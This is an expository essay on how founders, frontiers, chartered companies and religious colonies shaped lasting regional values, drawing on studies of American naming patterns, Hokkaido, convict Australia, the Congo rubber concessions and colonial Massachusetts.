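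Haddad illustrates the result with two Iowa counties created in 1851, Cherokee and Sioux. All of Cherokee's foreign-born settlers with known data came from countries where many women worked, while none of Sioux's came from such countries, and more women still work in Cherokee. But the 1860 census recorded only 58 people in Cherokee and 10 in Sioux. Dutch settlers began arriving in Sioux County in 1870 and gave it the Dutch character it still has. They are better candidates for its first effective settlers than the ten people counted in 1860. The example fits Zelinsky's doctrine but suggests that the first census can miss the settlers who shaped a county.

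Haddad also found that new arrivals followed earlier ones from the same country. If a larger share of a county's immigrants came from one country in 1850, a larger share still tended to come from there in 1930. Founders can therefore preserve their influence by attracting people who resemble them and so don't need to assimilate.

### Regional cultures in first names

Jaworski and Kimbrough (2026), in *The Emergence of Regional Cultures in the United States*, looked for lasting regional cultures in the names parents gave their children. Families and communities pass on naming habits, which neither laws nor markets directly control. The data covered white people in 1,344 counties in 1850, 2,054 in 1880 and 3,100 in 1930. The study left out Black Americans and immigrants because earlier censuses had badly undercounted them.

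They measured how similar two counties were by comparing the share of people with each name. If a_i and b_i are the shares with name i in the two counties, then

similarity = Σ(a_i × b_i) / (√Σa_i² × √Σb_i²)

The similarity is 1 if every name is equally common in both counties and 0 if the counties share no names. For example, if everyone is called John or Asa, with 60% Johns in one county and 40% in the other, the similarity is about 0.92. A computer program then repeatedly merged the most similar counties into larger groups. It used no information about where the counties were or who had settled them.

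When the program stopped at two groups, they formed a North and a South in all three years. The boundary followed the settlers' origins more closely than it followed the line between free and slave states. With seven groups, New England, the Mid-Atlantic and Appalachia appeared as separate regions, which is consistent with Fischer's account. This partly answers the complaint that Fischer chose his evidence to fit his regions, though it does not show that the regions' customs came from particular parts of Britain.

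Between 1880 and 1930, 94% of counties stayed in the same group, but only 67% did between 1850 and 1930, so most of the switching must have happened before 1880. If the two groups were equal in size and counties moved between them at random, about half would stay, so 67% is only about a third of the way from chance to perfect stability. Jaworski and Kimbrough found that counties beyond the Mississippi became more northern in their naming as settlement moved west. Some of those counties were still filling up in 1850, so the people there may not yet have formed the lasting community that Zelinsky's doctrine requires. But it would be too convenient to treat every county that switched as one whose real founders had not yet arrived.

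The program also drew a new boundary for each census, so a county near the boundary could change groups because names changed elsewhere, even if its own names hardly changed. The result is good evidence that regions lasted, but weaker evidence about any particular county.

Names are an imperfect guide to values, since a southern family in Ohio might keep naming sons after their grandfathers while adopting its neighbours' politics. *You're Not from Around Here* compared about half a million pairs of brothers whose first names suggested different regional origins. Men living in the North or Midwest in 1940 did worse in life if their names sounded southern, but differences between families explained the whole gap. Names therefore provide information about family background, but not about which parts of it parents passed on.

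Personality surveys measure what people are like more directly. The journalist Colin Woodard extended Zelinsky's doctrine in 2011 by dividing North America into regional "nations" with different founders. Lanning, Warfel and colleagues tested this division in *The Personality of American Nations* (2021), using data from over 75,000 people. Four of the nations stood out, including the Deep South and New Netherland, the area around New York City that the Dutch had settled. But individuals from different nations typically differed only slightly. Founders might still have shaped a region's laws or churches without much affecting its residents' personalities.

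### White southerners who moved away

Millions of white southerners moved to the North and West during the twentieth century. They are a difficult case for the doctrine because they arrived in places that already had founders, governments and churches. *The Other Great Migration* (2021), by Samuel Bazzi, Andreas Ferrara and co-authors, connects their movement with the rise of the "New Right" in American politics. Haddad cites the study as evidence that people with different cultural or political preferences can shape the values of the counties they join.

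If so, later arrivals can bring another region's founding culture with them as well as dilute the existing one. White southerners had advantages that most immigrants from Europe lacked. They already spoke English, and as citizens they could vote once they met local residence rules. They could also start churches like the ones they had left rather than join their neighbours' churches. All of this reduced the pressure to assimilate, which has the same effect in the model as lowering a.

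This may explain why Haddad found no effect from later settlers, since that part of her study covered only people born abroad. It also suggests how a regional culture can spread within a country after the frontier has closed. The migrants had to be numerous enough and have enough political rights to keep their own ways, but their destinations did not have to be empty.

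## What the frontier did to settlers' values

Even without later migrants, founders may lose control of a settlement's values, because life on thinly settled land may reward habits they did not intend to encourage. The historian Frederick Jackson Turner made the best-known claim of this kind in *The Significance of the Frontier in American History* (1893), where he argued that free land and the westward advance of settlement explained American development. In his account, the country's institutions had to change to suit the people crossing the continent.

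Turner thought the wilderness broke complex society down into self-reliant families who resented outside control. Free land also let poor people become owners, which made wealth more equal and encouraged democracy. Hartz believed almost the opposite, that settlers had brought their liberalism with them and the open land merely let it spread.

Both theories predict that Americans would be individualist, but two comparisons can help decide between them. If people with the same background settle both a frontier and an older region and then come to differ, inheritance alone can't explain the difference. If people with different backgrounds settle similar frontier land and stay different, the frontier can't have been the only influence.

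Settlers may differ from the people they left behind because unusual people chose to go (selection) or because life on the frontier changed them (adaptation). To tell these apart, researchers need to observe the same people before and after they move. Suppose 30% of families at home have some habit, compared with 36% of future migrants before they leave and 40% of the same migrants after they arrive. Selection then accounts for six points of the ten-point gap, and adaptation for at most the other four.

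### Total frontier experience

In *Frontier Culture* (2020), Bazzi, Fiszbein and Gebresilasse tested Turner's claim by comparing American counties. Like the Census Bureau, they drew the frontier line where population density fell below two people per square mile. They counted a county as frontier in any year when it was within 100 km of that line and had no more than six people per square mile. A county's total frontier experience is the number of such years between 1790 and 1890. For example, a county that came within range of the line in 1820 and passed six people per square mile in 1835 would have 15 years of frontier experience, while one first settled at the same time that passed six after five years would have only five.

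Bazzi and his co-authors used children's names to measure settlers' values. They reasoned that parents who avoid common names care more about standing out. They counted a name as unusual if it was not among the ten most common in that part of the country. They focused on children of American-born parents so that foreign names would not distort the results. Unusual names were more common in frontier counties, which also had proportionally more men and working-age adults.

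The differences outlasted the frontier. Today, people in counties with more frontier experience are more opposed to redistribution and public spending, and more of them vote Republican. The pattern appears in the North and South, and in urban and rural areas. Opposition to redistribution is more direct evidence for Turner than Republican voting, because the parties' positions have changed so much since 1890 that voting Republican today is a poor measure of frontier values.

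To separate selection from adaptation, Bazzi and colleagues linked census records to follow families as they moved. Parents who later went to the frontier were already more likely to choose unusual names, which is evidence of selection. They chose such names more often after they arrived, which suggests adaptation. This second comparison has to allow for birth order, because later children may get rarer names anyway once parents have used the family favourites. Isolated parents may also have known less about which names were popular.

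A second test used immigration. When many immigrants were entering the United States, the frontier moved faster and counties spent less time on it. The researchers could therefore compare counties whose time on the frontier differed partly for reasons unrelated to their own soil or people, and the link with individualism remained. The best reading of the study is that selection and adaptation both mattered. Haddad's results held after she controlled for frontier exposure, which suggests that inheritance could operate alongside both.

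Other studies have used the same measure. *Individualistic culture increases economic mobility in the United States* (2021) linked the culture of former frontier areas to greater economic mobility. In *Rugged Individualism and Collective Inaction During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Bazzi, Fiszbein and Gebresilasse found less social distancing in counties with longer frontier experience. This result is not fully independent evidence, since these counties also vote Republican and Republicans generally distanced less.

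Many historians disliked the 2020 study's attempt to revive Turner's thesis. *On the Frontier Thesis*, a blog essay about the study, describes their hostile comments on Twitter and also calls the thesis outdated. No statistical result could make Turner right that the land was free, since Native Americans lived on it.

### Why Latin America's frontiers had different effects

Open land does not seem to have been enough to make a society democratic. Brazil and Uruguay had at least as large a share of frontier as the United States, yet few people would say that the frontier made nineteenth-century Latin America democratic. *The Myth of the Frontier* (García-Jimeno and Robinson, 2011) estimates how much of each independent country in the Americas was frontier in 1850. The share was 72.5% in the United States, about 75% in Brazil by the paper's narrower measure, and 100% in Uruguay.

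García-Jimeno and Robinson attribute the difference to who got the land. In the United States, the Homestead Act of 1862 opened it to ordinary settlers. In Latin America, only Costa Rica and Colombia passed and enforced similar laws. Elsewhere, powerful families mostly allocated frontier land to themselves and their associates. Some Argentine settlers struggled to keep land they had opened, because officials broke their promises or local elites abused their power.

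García-Jimeno and Robinson therefore proposed a "conditional frontier thesis", in which a frontier's effects depend on the political institutions that already exist when people settle it. They tested this on 21 countries, using a score from 1 to 7 for how far other institutions limited the ruler's power in 1850. If C is that score, their main estimate for income per person in 2007 implies

effect of going from no frontier to all frontier = −$13,849 + $11,844 × C

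The table shows what this means for a country with ten percentage points more frontier land in 1850.

| Limits on the ruler in 1850 | Countries with this score | Implied difference in income, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nine countries | −$200 |
| 3 | Includes Costa Rica and Colombia | +$2,170 |
| 5 | Honduras | +$4,540 |
| 7 | United States and Canada | +$6,910 |

García-Jimeno and Robinson's estimates don't firmly support their conclusion that a frontier made countries with unchecked rulers poorer. The estimated loss is small compared with its uncertainty, and it almost disappears with an alternative map of South America's frontiers. The evidence is better for the weaker claim that frontiers did little to enrich such countries, but even that evidence depends heavily on the United States and Canada, the only countries with the top score for limits on rulers.

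The results for democracy are mixed. Over 1900 to 2007 as a whole, countries with larger frontiers tended to be more democratic, especially where rulers had faced strong limits in 1850. From 1950 onwards, they tended to be more democratic regardless of those limits, as Turner would have predicted.

Turner thought the frontier had produced America's land laws, whereas García-Jimeno and Robinson treat institutions as the starting point. Starting their study in 1850 can't settle which came first, because by then the eastern United States had been through two centuries of frontier settlement. That settlement could have helped create the limits on government that the study treats as given. García-Jimeno and Robinson concede that 1850 may be too late a starting date.

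### Hokkaido

English settlers came from a country that was already fairly individualist. Hokkaido, Japan's northern island, offers a test with settlers from a different culture. It was home to the indigenous Ainu and had few ethnic Japanese until the government began to settle it in the nineteenth century. According to *Tondenhei Settlers in Hokkaido*, published by Japan's land and transport ministry (MLIT), a programme launched in 1874 gave farmer-soldiers housing, land and tax exemptions. Most of them were samurai who had lost their livelihoods. Many farmers later moved to Hokkaido in search of land.

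The psychologist Shinobu Kitayama and colleagues compared American students with students in mainland Japan and two groups in Hokkaido, one born there and one from the mainland. The University of Michigan's *‘Cowboy’ culture can be seen in some Japanese* describes the results for 682 people. Mainland Japanese were happiest when they were with other people, while Americans and Hokkaido natives were happiest when they had achieved something themselves. Hokkaido natives were also as likely as Americans to explain people's behaviour by their character rather than their situation.

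A follow-up found that the old culture had survived too. Ishii, Kitayama and Uchida (2014), in *Voluntary settlement and its consequences on predictors of happiness*, asked students to recall ten kinds of situation and rate their emotions in each. They measured how closely happiness tracked pride and self-esteem, and how closely it tracked feelings of friendliness and closeness. When Hokkaido natives recalled a problem with a family member, happiness was strongly linked to closeness (0.69) and hardly at all to pride (0.05). Among Americans, the link to closeness was 0.04 and the link to pride was 0.43. In situations that mainly concerned themselves, such as having too much work, neither group showed a clear difference between the two links. Ishii and colleagues concluded that Hokkaido has a hybrid culture that is independent in some situations and closer to mainland Japan in others.

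Students who had grown up on the mainland gave answers broadly similar to those of Hokkaido natives, although they had lived on the island for an average of only about five months, very little time for the place to change their values. After a similar result, Kitayama and colleagues had suggested that Hokkaido attracts independent-minded people. If so, selection can continue long after a frontier has closed, and it may explain part of the difference that looks like a legacy of settlement. The students also attended particular universities, so they may not represent their regions.

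*A Cultural Task Analysis of Implicit Independence* compared North Americans with people in Britain, Germany and Japan. North Americans were more independent than the Europeans on several measures, but the Japanese were substantially less independent than all three Western groups. The researchers attributed North Americans' independence to both Western heritage and voluntary settlement. Together with the Hokkaido results, this suggests that a frontier can shift different cultures toward independence without making them alike.

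### Australia's missing women

Australia is a clearer case of adaptation because its convicts could not choose where to live. Britain transported 132,308 men and 24,960 women between 1787 and 1868, and officials assigned them to places that needed labour. Grosjean and Khattar, in *It's Raining Men! Hallelujah?*, used early colonial censuses to calculate the ratio of men to women in 91 counties. The ratio averaged about three to one overall and nearly 30 to one among convicts.

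Where women were scarcer, more of them married and fewer worked outside the home. Grosjean and Khattar argue that scarcity gave women more bargaining power within marriage, which they could use to avoid poorly paid work, and that people gradually came to see this division of work as proper. Attitudes to women's work today are slightly more conservative, by 0.06 standard deviations, in the average county than in one that had equal numbers of men and women. Women in counties where women had been scarcer work about 6% fewer hours for pay and have 2.3 more hours of leisure a week.

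A shortage of women may also have changed how men treated one another. Baranov, De Haas and Grosjean (2023), in *Men. Male-biased sex ratios and masculinity norms*, found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio of men to women among convicts was associated with 5.6% more men serving in the First World War. Today it is associated with 8.8% more assaults, a 20.2% higher male suicide rate and a 2.2 percentage point lower vote for same-sex marriage in the 2017 national ballot. Boys, but not girls, are also bullied more where this ratio was higher. Baranov and colleagues think men competing for wives came to value toughness and passed this on through families and schools.

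Both studies compare places within the same state, so differences in state law can't explain the results. They also control for the number of convicts, so the effects are less likely to come from a concentration of criminals. One weakness is that officials sent men where the work was, and that work could itself have affected later generations. The studies control for minerals, land and early occupations, but they can't measure everything that made a place suitable for male labour.

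If these explanations are correct, a local imbalance led settlers from similar backgrounds to develop different values within a few generations. No founder had chosen that imbalance to shape their descendants' beliefs, and some of the values remain even though the imbalance is gone.

### Neighbours who stayed different

Grosjean and Khattar also found evidence that attitudes adapted to frontier conditions were passed down from parents to children, and that newcomers did not acquire them simply by living in the same places. A county's historical sex ratio predicted conservative attitudes among residents with Australian-born parents but not among those with immigrant parents.

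Evon Vogt and Thomas O'Dea's 1953 comparison of two farming villages in New Mexico is a closer test of Turner's theory. Mormons had founded one, and homesteaders from Texas and Oklahoma had founded the other about 40 miles away in similar country. The Mormons bought land and built irrigation works together, while the homesteaders preferred to act alone. When both villages had a chance to gravel their streets, the Mormon families shared the cost. The homesteaders rejected a joint plan, and some paid for gravel in front of their own property.

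The Mormons could irrigate their land, while the homesteaders depended on rain. Shared water gives neighbours a reason to cooperate whatever their religion. But the gravel had nothing to do with water, so the different responses are fair evidence that each group had kept habits it brought with it.

### What a founder can control

Selection affects a founding charter at two stages. First, the charter attracts some people more than others, and those willing to accept the dangers of a frontier may be the least willing to obey the charter's rules. The economist Robin Hanson expects similar selection among space colonists. Second, once settlers arrive, some kinds of conduct bring them more land, children or imitators than others.

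A small advantage takes a long time to overturn a large majority. Suppose 95% of settlers follow the charter, and each of the others has 20% more successors in the next generation than a follower does, counting children and imitators. After ten generations about 75% of people still follow the charter, and followers remain the majority until the seventeenth. But if the others have twice as many successors, followers lose their majority in the fifth generation. Imitation makes an advantage this large more plausible, because a farmer who prospers by ignoring the rules can have many more imitators than children.

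Founders can change these rewards if they control access to land. They can grant land only to members who follow the rules, or require families to settle in villages where neighbours can watch one another. Latin American elites protected their position by deciding who received frontier land. Such control works less well when settlers can move beyond the founders' reach and farm without permission.

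## Colonies founded and governed by companies

Chartered companies controlled access to land more tightly than most founders could. A chartered company was a private company to which a state had given powers to trade in and govern a territory. Its directors could decide who received land, who worked it and which courts heard complaints. According to *Corporate America* (Bowie, 2018), seven of the thirteen colonies that became the United States began under corporations. But most directors wanted a profit, and few planned the societies that grew up around their trading posts and mines.

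Companies could pay for ventures that a king could not. A joint-stock company raised money by selling shares to almost anyone, so it could survive losses that would have ruined a single family. According to Publishers Weekly, such companies could sometimes outspend governments. *Empire, Incorporated* (Stern, 2023) argues that corporations drove British colonial expansion. Some officials thought companies should act first and the state should follow. In 1898, one praised a state for "remaining in the background until it is required to interfere" (quoted by Stern and repeated in Australian Book Review).

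### What a charter granted

The English crown claimed to own much of North America, so settlers who wanted secure title needed its permission. Charles I gave it to the Massachusetts Bay Company in 1629, in a charter that borrowed much of its wording from earlier ones. The perpetual grant gave the company's members a strip of land running from three miles north of the Merrimack River to three miles south of the Charles, and they owed the king a fifth of any gold or silver they found. It also allowed them to make laws that did not contradict England's, punish and pardon offenders, admit new members and fight off attackers. Other charters added a trade monopoly, such as the English East India Company's charter of 1600, which barred other English merchants from trading with Asia.

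A charter also set out how the company would run itself. Under the *Charter of Massachusetts Bay*, reproduced by Teaching American History, the company's members, known as freemen, were to choose a governor, a deputy governor and eighteen assistants from among themselves. In a London trading company, these officers were a chairman, a vice-chairman and directors. If all the members moved to the colony, the same rules would describe an elected government.

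### Virginia

The Virginia Company of London founded Jamestown in 1607, hoping to find gold. Under a new charter in 1609, it sold shares for £12.50 or more and promised investors a dividend after seven years, according to the Library of Congress' *Evolution of the Virginia Colony, 1611-1624*. The settlers found no gold, and most soon died. From 1610 the company's officers imposed martial law, under a code that *Introduction to Virginia's Charter and Early Legal System* traces to English practice in Ireland.

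Martial law did little to attract settlers, and in 1618 the company told its new governor, George Yeardley, to replace it with English common law, let settlers own land, and call an elected assembly, which first met in 1619. As *The Great Charter* points out, the company's leaders wrote these instructions without the king. They also offered 50 acres to anyone who paid for a migrant's passage. The company still kept control. Under the 1621 ordinance printed by USGenWeb, the assembly's laws were valid only if a company meeting in England ratified them.

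An attack by the Powhatan in 1622 and an epidemic the following winter reduced the Virginia colony to about 500 people. Royal investigators blamed most of the colony's very high death rate on disease and mismanagement, according to a Macmillan textbook. King James then took the Virginia Company to court using *quo warranto* ("by what authority"), an old procedure for challenging whether a charter permitted its holders' actions. Until 1620 the usual penalty had been to cancel the unauthorised act. That year the king's attorney general began to argue that the company should lose its whole charter, and in 1624 it did, on that argument.

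The king now appointed the governor and council, but most local government continued as before. The assembly's future was less certain. According to NPS History, the king's advisers were evasive when Virginians asked them to confirm it, and for several years the governor and council seem to have made laws themselves. Charles I did not formally recognise the assembly until 1639. It survived long after the company that created it had gone because planters who benefited from it kept asking for it. The land grants, originally meant to attract free settlers, also continued, and planters later claimed them for importing enslaved Africans as well as English servants.

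### How shareholders became citizens in Massachusetts

John Winthrop, a Puritan lawyer who had just lost a government post, studied Virginia's failure before he agreed to join the Massachusetts Bay Company. He thought the Virginia Company had cared too much about profit and had the wrong form of government, with a board in London trying to rule settlers in America. He and his allies argued that people of good standing would emigrate only if they could govern themselves. In August 1629 the Massachusetts Bay Company voted to move its government and charter to New England. The members who were leaving agreed to buy out the others over seven years.

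Company membership became close to citizenship, since the members, called freemen, elected the people who governed the colony. From 1631 only church members could become freemen, so many residents paid taxes to a company in which they could not vote.

At first the leaders paid little attention to the charter's wording. In 1630 they stopped freemen from electing the governor directly. When someone asked Winthrop in 1632 whether the charter limited his authority, he answered that it made him governor and so gave him every power that governors had under English law. Meanwhile, rivals in England with their own claims to the land were asking the king's advisers to act against the company. In 1634 a group of freemen asked to see the charter, which the leaders had kept hidden, and learned that it entitled them to annual elections and a part in making laws. They claimed both rights and voted Winthrop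 out as governor.

In 1635 Charles I's lawyers challenged the Massachusetts Bay Company's charter in a *quo warranto* case, which required the company to show its legal authority. The company's board, shareholders and charter were two or three months away by ship, whereas the Virginia Company's had all been in England. The company sent no one to defend the case, and in 1637 the court ordered the charter seized, but nobody in England could reach it. The colonists prepared to resist by force, and Charles, who was soon fighting a civil war, never enforced the judgment.

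Bowie argues that this threat turned the company's charter from a business document into a constitution. If one unauthorised act could destroy the government, everyone had a reason to check the government's acts against the charter. In the late 1630s, opponents of a new council whose members served for life stripped it of its special powers because the charter mentioned no such office. When dissidents complained to Parliament in 1646 about arbitrary rule, the company replied with a chart that matched its laws to clauses in the charter. But Winthrop observed that people followed the charter strictly when it helped them and ignored it otherwise.

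The crown revoked the charter in 1684. History of Massachusetts' *Massachusetts Bay Colony Charter of 1629* lists illegal foreign trade, an unauthorised mint and laws against Quakers among the reasons. A royal governor took over in 1686 and ruled without an elected assembly. In 1689 about a thousand armed farmers marched into Boston and demanded the charter back. A compromise charter in 1691 restored the assembly but let the crown choose the governor, and it made property instead of church membership the test for voting.

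### From charters to the US Constitution

*Is the U.S. Government a Corporation?* (Ciepley, 2017) extends the argument to the whole country. Ciepley argues that Americans learned from company charters to think of a constitution as a written document in which a sovereign creates and limits a government. In his view, the framers of the US Constitution replaced the king with the people as the sovereign issuing the charter. He also traces amendments and judicial review (the power of courts to strike down laws that conflict with the constitution) to corporate practices.

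The continuity is easiest to see in Connecticut and Rhode Island, which kept their seventeenth-century corporate charters as state constitutions well into the nineteenth century. But colonies that had never been companies, such as Pennsylvania and Maryland, also wrote constitutions in 1776. They may have copied their neighbours, or perhaps any rebels who had just rejected a king would have wanted written rules. Britain had the same companies but never adopted a written constitution, so charters alone were not enough to produce one. Bowie's explanation fits that contrast well, because the colonists lived under their charter and feared losing it, whereas a company's charter had little to do with most people in Britain.

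### Companies that became founders by accident

In 1652 the Dutch East India Company set up a station at the Cape of Good Hope to grow vegetables and supply ships on their way to Asia. In 1657 it released nine employees to farm as "free burghers", who had to sell their crops to the company at prices it set. In 1658 it landed two shiploads of enslaved people. The company's directors asked in 1717 whether free European workers would serve the colony better than slaves, but only one member of the Cape's governing council preferred them. By the 1790s slaves outnumbered burghers.

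Britain seized the Cape in 1795, when the company was close to collapse. Slavery lasted until the 1830s, and Dutch law still underlies much of South Africa's private law. Company officials decided to rely on slaves because they wanted to feed passing ships cheaply, whereas Hartz traced the country's development to the outlook its Dutch settlers had brought.

The English East India Company started with warehouses on the Indian coast and hired soldiers to protect them. After its army won control of Bengal, the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect the province's taxes in 1765, and taxation became more important to it than trade. In 1793 it fixed Bengal's land tax permanently and recognised the local tax collectors as landowners, an arrangement that lasted until the 1950s. Parliament took over the company's powers in stages, imposing supervision in 1773 after the company nearly went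 bankrupt, ending its trade in 1833, and transferring India to the crown in 1858 after a major rebellion. The company left a system of taxation and administration but no settler society, because few of its employees stayed.

The Hudson's Bay Company's 1670 charter covered all the land draining into Hudson Bay, more than a third of modern Canada. The company traded in furs, and it discouraged settlement for most of its history because farmers would have driven away the animals and the Indigenous trappers it depended on. When it sold Canada its claim to this land in 1869, nobody consulted the people of the Red River settlement, most of whom were Métis, people of mixed Indigenous and European descent. They formed their own government under Louis Riel and won the creation of the province of Manitoba in 1870. The company's largest legacy was its effect on the border between Canada and the United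 States, because its claim to a region it had barely settled passed to Canada.

Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company, chartered in 1889, expected to find a second great goldfield north of the Limpopo River. It promised each member of its first settler column 3,000 acres and fifteen gold claims. The company found less gold than it expected, so it sold land to white farmers, moved Africans into reserves and taxed their huts, which pushed many of them to work for wages. It paid its shareholders no dividend in more than thirty years of governing. In 1922 an almost entirely white electorate voted for self-government, and company rule in Southern Rhodesia ended the next year. The settlers then extended the company's land policy with a 1930 law that reserved about half the land for whites, who were about 5 percent of the population. White farmers still held much of the best land in 2000.

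### Rubber concessions in the Congo

These companies left so much behind that the effect of company rule is hard to isolate. Lowes and Montero, in *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (2021), found a better test in the Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium owned personally from 1885 to 1908. In 1892 his government gave two companies, Abir and Anversoise, the sole right to extract rubber from large areas in the north. Officials knew little about the interior, so they defined the concessions by river basins. The companies left in 1906.

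The companies invested almost nothing. Each man had to deliver about 4 kg of dried rubber every two weeks, which took about ten days out of fourteen in one district. Armed guards recruited from elsewhere took families hostage and whipped and killed people who missed the quota. The guards had to produce a severed human hand for every bullet they used. Village chiefs had to enforce the quotas, and in July 1902 the company had 44 chiefs in prison around a single post.

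Lowes and Montero used health surveys from 2007 and 2014 to compare people living just inside the old boundaries with people just outside. Terrain, rainfall, disease risk and the available records of earlier societies were similar on both sides. People inside had about 1.4 fewer years of schooling, where the average was about five, and were roughly a quarter less wealthy. Women and children inside were also about 9 percentile points shorter for their age.

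A river basin might matter for some other reason, so the researchers repeated the comparison at the edges of the Congo's other major basins and mostly found smaller effects. They couldn't measure who had fled during the rubber years. If the most able people escaped across the boundary, their flight would explain part of the gap, but the researchers calculated that it would have had to be very common to explain all of it.

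To find out why the effects of fourteen years of extraction had lasted a century, they surveyed 520 people in Gemena, a town that colonial officials founded in the 1920s. Most residents' families came from villages on either side of the boundary. Chiefs in villages inside the old concessions were 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected and provided fewer services, such as maintaining roads and settling disputes. The companies had replaced uncooperative chiefs with compliant ones, whose families in some places became permanent ruling lineages.

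The companies probably did not introduce hereditary rule, however. Lowes and Montero compared the two sides using older ethnographic records, in which nearly all local headmen near the boundary already inherited their positions. The present gap may therefore have opened because villages outside the concessions later adopted elections while those inside did not.

Lowes and Montero expected that people who could not rely on their chiefs would rely more on one another. People whose families came from the concessions did report more trust in others and stronger support for sharing income. In experiments, they gave away no more of their own money than others did, but they took about 5 percentage points more of what another player had earned. The researchers interpret this as support for redistribution, though it could also mean less respect for other people's earnings. Once they lived in Gemena,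 migrants from inside and outside the concessions had similar schooling and incomes but kept their different attitudes. This suggests that the poverty is tied mainly to the villages and their institutions rather than to the families.

The abuses continued for a time after Leopold's rule ended. Belgium took over the colony in 1908 and announced a clean break, but *After Red Rubber* documents violence by concession companies and soldiers in one district up to 1914.

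### What made revocation possible

Every one of these companies eventually lost the power to govern. In *Outsourcing Empire*, reviewed in Connections, the political scientists Andrew Phillips and J. C. Sharman emphasise a change in British ideas. By the late eighteenth century, writers on political economy were sharply distinguishing government from the market. The East India Company both traded and governed, so critics wanted its trade opened to competition and its political powers returned to the state. Phillips and Sharman think this precedent explains why the companies Britain chartered in the late nineteenth century, when it again wanted investors to pay for its empire, were weak and short-lived.

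Ideas gave Parliament a justification for taking control, but the companies also needed the state's help. The East India Company asked for a government loan in 1772 and relied on royal troops in 1857. Owners who lived at home could lose their colony in court there, as Virginia's did, or give it up in return for a payment.

| Company | End of its rule | What the owners received |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia Company | 1624 | No payment |
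| Massachusetts Bay Company | 1684 | No payment |
| Dutch East India Company, at the Cape | 1795 | No payment, though the Dutch state took on its debts |
| English East India Company | 1858 | A guaranteed 10.5% dividend until 1874 |
| Hudson's Bay Company | 1870 | £300,000 and a twentieth of the fertile land |
| British South Africa Company, in Southern Rhodesia | 1923 | £3.75 million, and it kept the mineral rights |

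The last three companies in the table gave up their powers on generous terms. Governing was expensive, and investors could do better by keeping land, minerals or a guaranteed income and leaving the state to pay for police and courts.

States also found it easier to remove a company than to undo what it had built. A new governor could take over the existing land titles, tax rolls and courts on the first day, and the settlers who held the titles would usually support the change. Replacing the titles would have made enemies of them. Revoking a company's charter therefore changed who ruled but left most of the company's rules about land and labour in place.

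The history of Massachusetts shows the limits of a home state's control over a colony. The crown tried to take the colony's charter in 1637, when the king was weak and the colony distant, but failed. It succeeded in 1684, when England was stronger and the colony still had only about 50,000 people. In 1774, when the population had passed 200,000, Parliament again changed the colony's charter to reduce its self-government. War began the following spring, and this time twelve other colonies joined Massachusetts.

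## Colonies founded to preserve a religion

Religious founders moved to protect a way of life, and they made rules to stop their descendants from changing it. The directors of most chartered companies, by contrast, cared little about what their settlers believed. Religious colonies are therefore the best historical test of whether founders can preserve values on purpose.

### Puritan Massachusetts

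The Puritans who settled Massachusetts wanted self-governing congregations under magistrates who shared their faith. They did not want religious freedom for everyone else. Only church members could vote, and to join a church people usually had to convince the congregation that they had experienced a religious conversion.

The colonists also tried to control new churches and settlers. The Massachusetts Historical Society's *Proposed Order of the General Court*, which the assembly considered in 1636, would have stopped anyone from forming a church without the consent of the assembly and neighbouring churches. Later laws included a similar rule. In May 1637 the assembly ruled that nobody could settle without a magistrate's permission.

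In *A Declaration in Defense of an Order of Court*, Winthrop argued that a commonwealth rests on its members' consent, so outsiders have no right to join without it. He thought that one able person who firmly held mistaken beliefs could do more harm than ten irreligious people who might still reform. His argument assumed that the land belonged to the colonists, which its earlier inhabitants had good reason to dispute.

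Massachusetts banished the minister Roger Williams in 1635 and the religious teacher Anne Hutchinson in 1637. Both moved to neighboring land that became Rhode Island, where exiles from Massachusetts built a more tolerant colony. Massachusetts also banished Quakers, who kept returning. It hanged four of them between 1659 and 1661, including Mary Dyer, before Charles II forbade further executions.

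The founders' children were a harder problem because fewer of them reported a conversion, and unconverted parents could not have their children baptised. If 60% of members' children converted and nobody else did, members would make up only 22% of the founders' great-grandchildren. The churches lowered their requirements to avoid losing most of the next generation. In 1662 a synod of ministers and church delegates endorsed the Half-Way Covenant, which let baptised but unconverted parents have their children baptised without giving those parents the other privileges of membership. Conservatives feared lower standards, and some churches split.

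The Massachusetts assembly founded Harvard in 1636, largely because the colonists feared being left with uneducated ministers once the first generation had died. The college was meant to keep the ministry sound, and it did train ministers, but it could not ensure that its own teachers would keep the founders' beliefs. In 1805 it gave its leading chair of divinity to Henry Ware, a Unitarian, who rejected the doctrine of the Trinity.

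The religious test for voting ended under outside pressure. The crown's property test required voters to have land worth 40 shillings a year or other property worth £40 (Colonial Society of Massachusetts, *Charter of the Province of the Massachusetts Bay 1691*).

Tax-supported churches lasted much longer. According to the Massachusetts Historical Society's *Legal Papers of John Adams, volume 2*, a 1692 law made each town pay an "able, learned, orthodox" minister approved by a majority of its churchgoing voters. The minister was nearly always a Congregationalist, as the Puritans' successors were known. Dissenters who supported their own church had to pay for both.

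In 1728 the assembly exempted Quakers and Baptists from these taxes, four years after the king's Privy Council had intervened on behalf of two mostly Quaker towns. A religious revival in the 1740s then divided the Congregationalists, and many who broke away became Baptists. Opponents accused these converts of being "dipped to wash away their taxes", a charge that seems to have been largely unfounded. The assembly tightened the rules in 1753. A Baptist claiming exemption now needed a certificate from his minister and two church members, and three other Baptist churches had to vouch for the signers. In 1769 officials in the town of Ashfield sold Baptists' land to collect unpaid church taxes. In 1771 the Privy Council struck down the law that had allowed the sales.

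Massachusetts kept its church taxes after independence ended the Privy Council's authority there. Most people in the state still thought morality depended on religion, according to a chapter summarised by Legal History Blog (2020), but they disagreed sharply about using taxes to support Congregationalist churches. The 1780 constitution preserved the taxes but let people direct their payments to a minister of their own denomination.

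During the 1820s, many orthodox believers stopped defending the system their ancestors had created, which was supposed to protect them. *Baker v. Fales*, in the First Amendment Encyclopedia, describes an 1820 case from Dedham, where the parish, which included people who were not church members, had chosen a Unitarian minister. Most church members objected and left, but the state's highest court gave the church's property to those who stayed. The ruling meant that orthodox believers could lose their churches under the system. Voters abolished the taxes in 1833, although *Denominating A People* finds that dissent inside and outside the churches had already weakened the system.

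### Quaker Pennsylvania

William Penn founded Pennsylvania in 1681 as a refuge for religious dissenters, especially his fellow Quakers, according to Teaching American History's *Resolution Regarding Quaker Pacifists*. Quakers refused to fight or swear oaths. They also believed that governments should not force anyone's conscience, so Penn could not keep out other believers as Winthrop had.

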